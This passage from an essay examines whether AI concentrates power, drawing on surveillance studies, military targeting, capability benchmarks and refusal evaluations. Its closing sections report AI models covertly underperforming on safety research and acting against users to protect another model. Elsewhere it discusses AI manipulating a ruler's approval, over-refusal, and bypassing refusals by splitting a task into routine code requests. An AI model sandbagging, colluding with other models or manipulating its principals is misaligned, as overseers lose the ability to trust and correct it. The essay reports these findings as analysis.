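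Honest advice might not be enough. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one commenter asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers when good ones are available, and cited a list of cases by AI researcher Steve Byrnes. Hugo Chávez, for example, could have asked nearly any economist in the world about price controls in Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. A truthful AI might have told him they would cause shortages, but it could not have made him ask or listen.

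Leaders may also understand the advice and still not follow it. One of the paper's authors imagines someone accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough rivals accept such a deal, a leader who cares about the distant future has to accept it too or lose influence now. Leaders who cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no split that everyone considers fair.

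The 2026 calls for a slowdown support Davidson's view, since the heads of leading AI companies saw a danger in racing. But no agreement yet binds their companies to slow down.

### Who protects property after AI replaces labour

Davidson's argument about the economy assumes that people will keep what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took a similar assumption much further, and Mowshowitz examined their reasoning in *Dos Capital*. They argued that once AI and robots can do all work, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the most patient investors will keep getting further ahead. If two families start with equal wealth but earn 10% and 8% a year, one will be about six times as rich as the other after a century. Trammell and Patel considered owners whose heirs might eventually hold whole galaxies,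 and they proposed heavy taxes on wealth.

Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks some unstated premises are very unlikely. Governments would have to respect property without limit indefinitely, and people would have to keep making sensible decisions in a world they barely understood. AI systems would also have to continue to own little property. If the law lets them own capital, the ones that invest best will end up with most of it. If it doesn't, he expects them to have trouble making contracts and trading. Davidson would presumably let them trade on behalf of human owners, much as fund managers do now.

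Property already depends on the state, and Davidson asked why that would matter more once people lived on capital instead of wages. A commenter answering for Kulveit compared a worker, who can still earn a living after losing her savings, with a pensioner, who may go hungry after losing his pension. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, so ordinary investors can now buy its shares. Davidson thinks such restrictions mean wealth will flow to the people allowed to invest, which again is power concentration among humans.

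Owners would also have less leverage over the state. Governments hesitate to seize companies today partly because investment might collapse and skilled people might leave. The engineers at Yukos stayed, and if AI ran every company, a government could count on the same after any seizure. By Emerson's rule, the state would gain power over owners, because they would still need it as much as ever and it would have little need of any particular owner.

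Governments would not necessarily seize everything at once. The officials and executives in charge when AI arrives will mostly be rich people with an interest in existing property rights. If they build AI that follows the law as written, the simplest course will be to keep that law, and anyone who wants to replace it will have to persuade the others. Property rights could therefore last a long time. But they would last because the people or systems that control the use of force chose to uphold them, and owning shares would not give anyone a say in that choice.

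Powerful AI systems might find property rights useful for avoiding conflicts with one another, but that wouldn't necessarily protect people. Wolf packs mostly keep out of each other's territory because an intruder risks a fight, but people building a road through the forest ignore those territories. Guive Assadi has suggested giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that the systems might then end up with nearly everything and use the law to take the rest, as other groups have done to rich minorities that could not defend themselves.

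### A ruler who depends on AI

A ruler with no rivals and secure property would still need his AI to tell him what is going on and to carry out his wishes. An AI that obeys one person, which many writers treat as the extreme case of human power, may be harder to build than it sounds.

Suppose a billionaire tells a superintelligent AI to make Mars habitable as fast as possible. If the AI follows his words literally, it may strip the Earth for materials. So it has to work out what he meant, including whether he would give up the redwood forests to have Mars ready a year sooner. He has never thought about most of these questions. His answers might change overnight, and they would also depend on how the AI asked, because any way of asking pushes him towards some answers.

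An AI might serve a leader well if it cares about what he would want after careful thought. An AI that aims only for his approval could get it more easily by turning him into someone who approves of whatever is convenient. He would still give orders, and different orders would still produce different results, so he would have control by the usual test. But the AI would have had a large part in deciding which orders he gave.

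In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that a dictator who trusts an AI to watch his subordinates could become its puppet. He compares this to what happened in Rome after the emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26. Sejanus, who commanded his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him there and became the most powerful man in Rome. Harari thinks dictators are especially exposed because an AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating only one person, whereas in a democracy it would also have to get past legislators, courts and newspapers.

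Tiberius eventually escaped Sejanus. His sister-in-law Antonia warned him through a slave she trusted, according to the ancient historian Josephus. He secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and Sejanus was dead by the end of AD 31. Tiberius needed a source of information that Sejanus didn't control and someone else who could take over the guard. A ruler who buys AI from several companies might have both, unless the systems are so alike that they mislead him in the same way. Even then he would be exchanging one dependence for another, as Tiberius did with Macro, who had him smothered six years later, according to Tacitus.

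## Evidence from AI systems in use and under test

Most arguments about AI and power concern systems that nobody has built yet. But police forces, armies and companies already use AI for work that people used to do, and researchers have tested whether current models refuse requests that a conscientious official might refuse. There is decent evidence about which tasks AI can do, but much less about whether using it has increased the control of the people who give orders.

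### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, is the first large study of whether AI helps an autocracy keep control. The researchers searched almost three million Chinese government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared these with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

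Local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding area) was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that had just had unrest bought more and were also likely to have more of it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects protests but which the police can't choose. They asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in prefectures that already owned more of the technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation rise in the unrest that the weather predicted went with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in actual unrest.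 One standard deviation more AI lowered that figure:

0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

So the extra AI cut the effect of the weather by an estimated quarter, though the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about a half. The reduction was larger where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that well-run prefectures simply had both more AI and less unrest.

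Police departments that bought the technology hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the closest the study comes to direct evidence that a ruler needs fewer helpers, but it covers only new recruits, so it doesn't show how much the whole force shrank. The shift to desk jobs may matter as much as the drop in hiring. Milgram's participants were most obedient when someone else gave the shocks, and an officer who matches faces at a desk may likewise be less inclined to refuse than one who has to confront the crowd.

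Facial recognition could also help a ruler without replacing anyone. In Cason and Mui's game, participants resisted together more often when leaders couldn't tell who had resisted earlier. A camera that identifies people in a crowd makes joint resistance less likely, because it lets the police visit them one at a time afterwards.

None of this is much evidence about the people closest to the ruler. The study counted unrest in the streets, but insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's records. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

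### Choosing targets with fewer people

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find and track possible targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using Maven in exercises could match the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000.

That hundredfold reduction applies to only one part of the operation, and it comes from comparing an exercise with a war. Suppose an air campaign needs 2,000 people to choose targets and 50,000 to fly, repair, supply and guard the aircraft. Replacing the 2,000 with 20 cuts the total by less than 4%. But the people who choose targets are the ones most likely to notice that a target is unlawful, so the campaign could lose most of the people in a position to object while staying almost the same size.

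Maven's use in 2026 shows how little time the remaining people might have. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a day, with half of them on duty at any time, they could spend about 14 minutes on each. They could refuse to approve a strike, but they would seldom have time to find a reason to. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir, which runs Maven's software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

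The military also depends on companies that it didn't need before. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, notes that Maven began as a $70 million contract, with $9 million for Google, and grew into a $1.5 billion programme, with nearly $800 million for Palantir. During the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

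Severini concludes that power is moving from citizens to firms. He doubts that governments could solve this by nationalising the firms, because the staff might leave. The engineers at Yukos stayed when Russia nationalised the oil company, but they had fewer places to go than AI researchers have.

Maven's history suggests that the firms' leverage is limited too. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested. Their joint refusal succeeded at Google, but Palantir took over and the programme grew to about twenty times its original value. By Emerson's rule, a supplier has leverage only if the army can't find another one.

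### The people behind unmanned weapons

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using only ground vehicles with machine guns and drones carrying grenades. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Severini writes that not a single Ukrainian was on the battlefield. But soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the commander still needed soldiers to obey.

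Unmanned weapons can keep their crews safer and still depend on more people than the weapons they replace. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported a US Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. Better software has probably reduced these numbers since then.

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues more broadly against expecting wars to be fought with few people. It collects earlier predictions that proved wrong. In 2017, for example, a British intelligence analyst predicted that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024, it had 1.28 million people on active duty and far fewer robots.

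The essay compares drones with the nuclear weapons that the United States built up in the 1950s, partly to make up for having fewer troops than the Soviet Union. The nuclear weapons failed to deter small wars and were no use in fighting them. The essay argues that when evenly matched countries fight for survival, both escalate until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

Controlling territory seems to take especially large numbers of troops. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000. The Soviet Union had used four times as many in 1968 to put down a rebellion in Czechoslovakia, a country about a fifth the size of Ukraine. This fits the objection to Arendt that ruling people takes more than the ability to destroy them.

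However, the argument draws on past wars, none of which involved machines that could patrol a city by themselves. It is also about long wars between strong states. Someone who wanted to seize a parliament would need to overpower a few hundred guards for a few hours, and the Lyptsi assault is probably a better guide to that than the Second World War.

Falling troop numbers don't prove that armies need fewer soldiers either, because they may reflect trouble recruiting. The British Army shrank by 30% after 2000, from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950, and the American force is at its smallest since 1940. But the US Army has had so much trouble finding recruits that it cut its 2024 recruiting target from 65,000 to 55,000.

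Spending per service member is more informative. The base American defence budget was about $320,000 for each active-duty member in 2008, and the 2024 request was about $700,000, a rise of about half after inflation. Nearly 40% of the 2025 request was for buying and developing equipment. The Pentagon was therefore relying more on its suppliers for each service member, though the figures don't show how much of this was due to AI.

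### How much skilled work AI can do

Progress has been much faster in office work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released on November 9, 2026. The next-best model in its comparison scored 21.3%.

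A score of 41% does not mean that a company could do without 41% of its freelancers, because someone has to find out which results are good. Suppose 100 projects would take people 20 hours each, and checking an AI's attempt takes 2 hours:

work left for people = 100 × 2 + 59 × 20 = 1,380 hours

People would still work 69% of the original 2,000 hours. If the AI succeeded on 80% of projects, they would work 30%, and checking would take a third of that time. A client who already had to check the freelancers' work would save more.

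These freelancers could lose leverage well before they lost their jobs. The 59 projects that still need a person would attract the people who used to do the other 41, so clients could replace anyone who asked for more money. If the remaining projects needed a rare skill, the few people who had it would gain leverage instead. The index doesn't distinguish these cases. It also tests one finished project at a time, so it doesn't measure knowledge of a particular organisation, which is often what makes an official or an engineer hard to replace.

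In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. They did this for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On largely software tasks, the length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, in about nine months models would be completing month-long tasks half the time.

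The same tests showed weaknesses on tasks where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, then, a leader who replaced his staff with AI would lose much of the judgment needed to choose what to work on. But a would-be dictator may not need much of that judgment, and he could get it from a few trusted people.

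The leading AI companies are the best placed to automate their own work, and AI already writes most of their code, but they haven't shrunk so far. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees when they forced its board to take back Sam Altman in 2023, and about 10,500 by July 2026. We can't tell from this growth whether employees could still stop the company by leaving, because a company might hire thousands of salespeople while its research comes to depend on fewer people.

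*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But this does not necessarily mean that any of Anthropic's researchers have become dispensable.

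Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The reason is understandable, and Anthropic did let METR see the evidence. But this still means that if a laboratory came to need only a handful of researchers, the public would find out only if the company allowed it or somebody leaked it.

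### Asking a model to be one of the "many hands"

As AI takes over work from people who could have refused to do it, their check on power might partly survive if the AI could refuse too. Anthropic has tried to build this kind of refusal into its models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company wrote that people trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to consider itself one of the "many hands" that such seizures have required and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request.

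The constitution offers some criteria for judging whether power is legitimate. One is whether someone is gaining it by methods widely accepted as fair, such as winning an election or making a better product, or by fraud and coercion. Others are whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

This is close to Sharp's theory of power, but a developer can retrain a model to stop objecting much faster than a general can retrain an army. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining, with good reason, since nobody yet knows how to be sure that a model's values are right. But this means that a model's refusal lasts only as long as the people who control its training want it to.

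### Do models refuse?

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. They wrote 576 such requests, on topics from workplace promotions to government, and 192 others that models often refuse for unrelated reasons.

| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
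| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from one person | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something unrelated to power that models often refuse | 20.3% |

The models seem to respond to the concerns in the constitution. All 24 refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else, and they were three times as likely to refuse if the loser was a whole society instead of one person. But even then they helped more often than not. Some of that help was probably fine, because the requests involved no illegal or harmful methods, and ordinary politics is largely people trying to take power from one another.

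Refusal rates did not clearly depend on how powerful the user already was. Martorell and colleagues found no effect within any single type of request, and only a modest effect when they combined the types. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent power concentration, because the same request is more dangerous from someone who already dominates a country than from a newcomer.

The tests also measured only a model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching reasoning on made refusals less common.

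Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* used more blatant requests, such as designing a system to identify protest organisers. It tested five models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall instead asked for routine help with computer code, without stating the purpose, all five models complied almost every time, even though the code made the purpose fairly obvious. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour.

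This is probably closer to how an actual government would use AI, since people in large organisations also do harmful work one routine task at a time. A clerk who maintained that database might not object either, but he would know where he worked and might eventually talk to someone who knew what the scores were for.

Newer models appear to do better. *The Alignment Tax*, published on the website Live in the Future, reports later results in which Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 attempts that built up gradually through a code base, while DeepSeek V3.2 resisted none of 21. There are two reasons for caution. The website is little known, and Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train its models as well as to test them. A model that has practised on a test may do well on it without having become better at recognising new cases, so Hall wants future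 scenarios kept secret.

The most compliant model matters more than the average across models, because someone who wants help with repression can try all 24 and use whichever one complies, provided it is good enough for the job. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so a government can run them on its own computers, where no company can see the requests or cut off access.

Hall himself thinks the most powerful people could get around any refusal. The head of an AI company could change the model, and a senior official might get access to a special version. Tests of public models can't detect either workaround. They are more informative about a mayor or police chief who has to use what is on the market.

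Similar gaps appear in propaganda, which used to require willing writers. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models on real examples of authoritarian governments trying to sway opinion abroad. They could get most models to help at least some of the time. Some models invented details that made the false claims more harmful, while others toned the claims down. The findings suggest that a government would have little trouble finding a model to write propaganda, though they don't show whether readers would believe it.

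Refusals can also favour the people in charge. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Suppose a model refuses to help a police chief track dissidents and also refuses to help the dissidents avoid him. The chief still has his officers, but the dissidents may have nobody else to ask. So a model that refuses often could leave a ruler's opponents worse off than one that refuses less often and whose refusals depend on who is asking and why.

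### Disobedience that nobody can rely on

AI systems sometimes fail to do what their owners want even when nobody has trained them to refuse. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. In simulations Anthropic ran on models from six companies, some models failed by carrying out harmful requests, and some by acting against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

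A leader who replaced his staff with today's models therefore could not count on complete obedience. This might make a cautious leader hesitate, but it gives everyone else little protection. An AI that quietly does bad work might do so on a lawful order but carry out an unlawful one well. Its owner can also rerun the task, have another model check the result, or train the behavior away once he notices it.

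The South Korean soldiers who moved slowly on the night of martial law were also quietly disobeying, but they did so because of what the president had ordered. A model that underperforms for reasons its developers can't identify may not do so when it is given a similar order.
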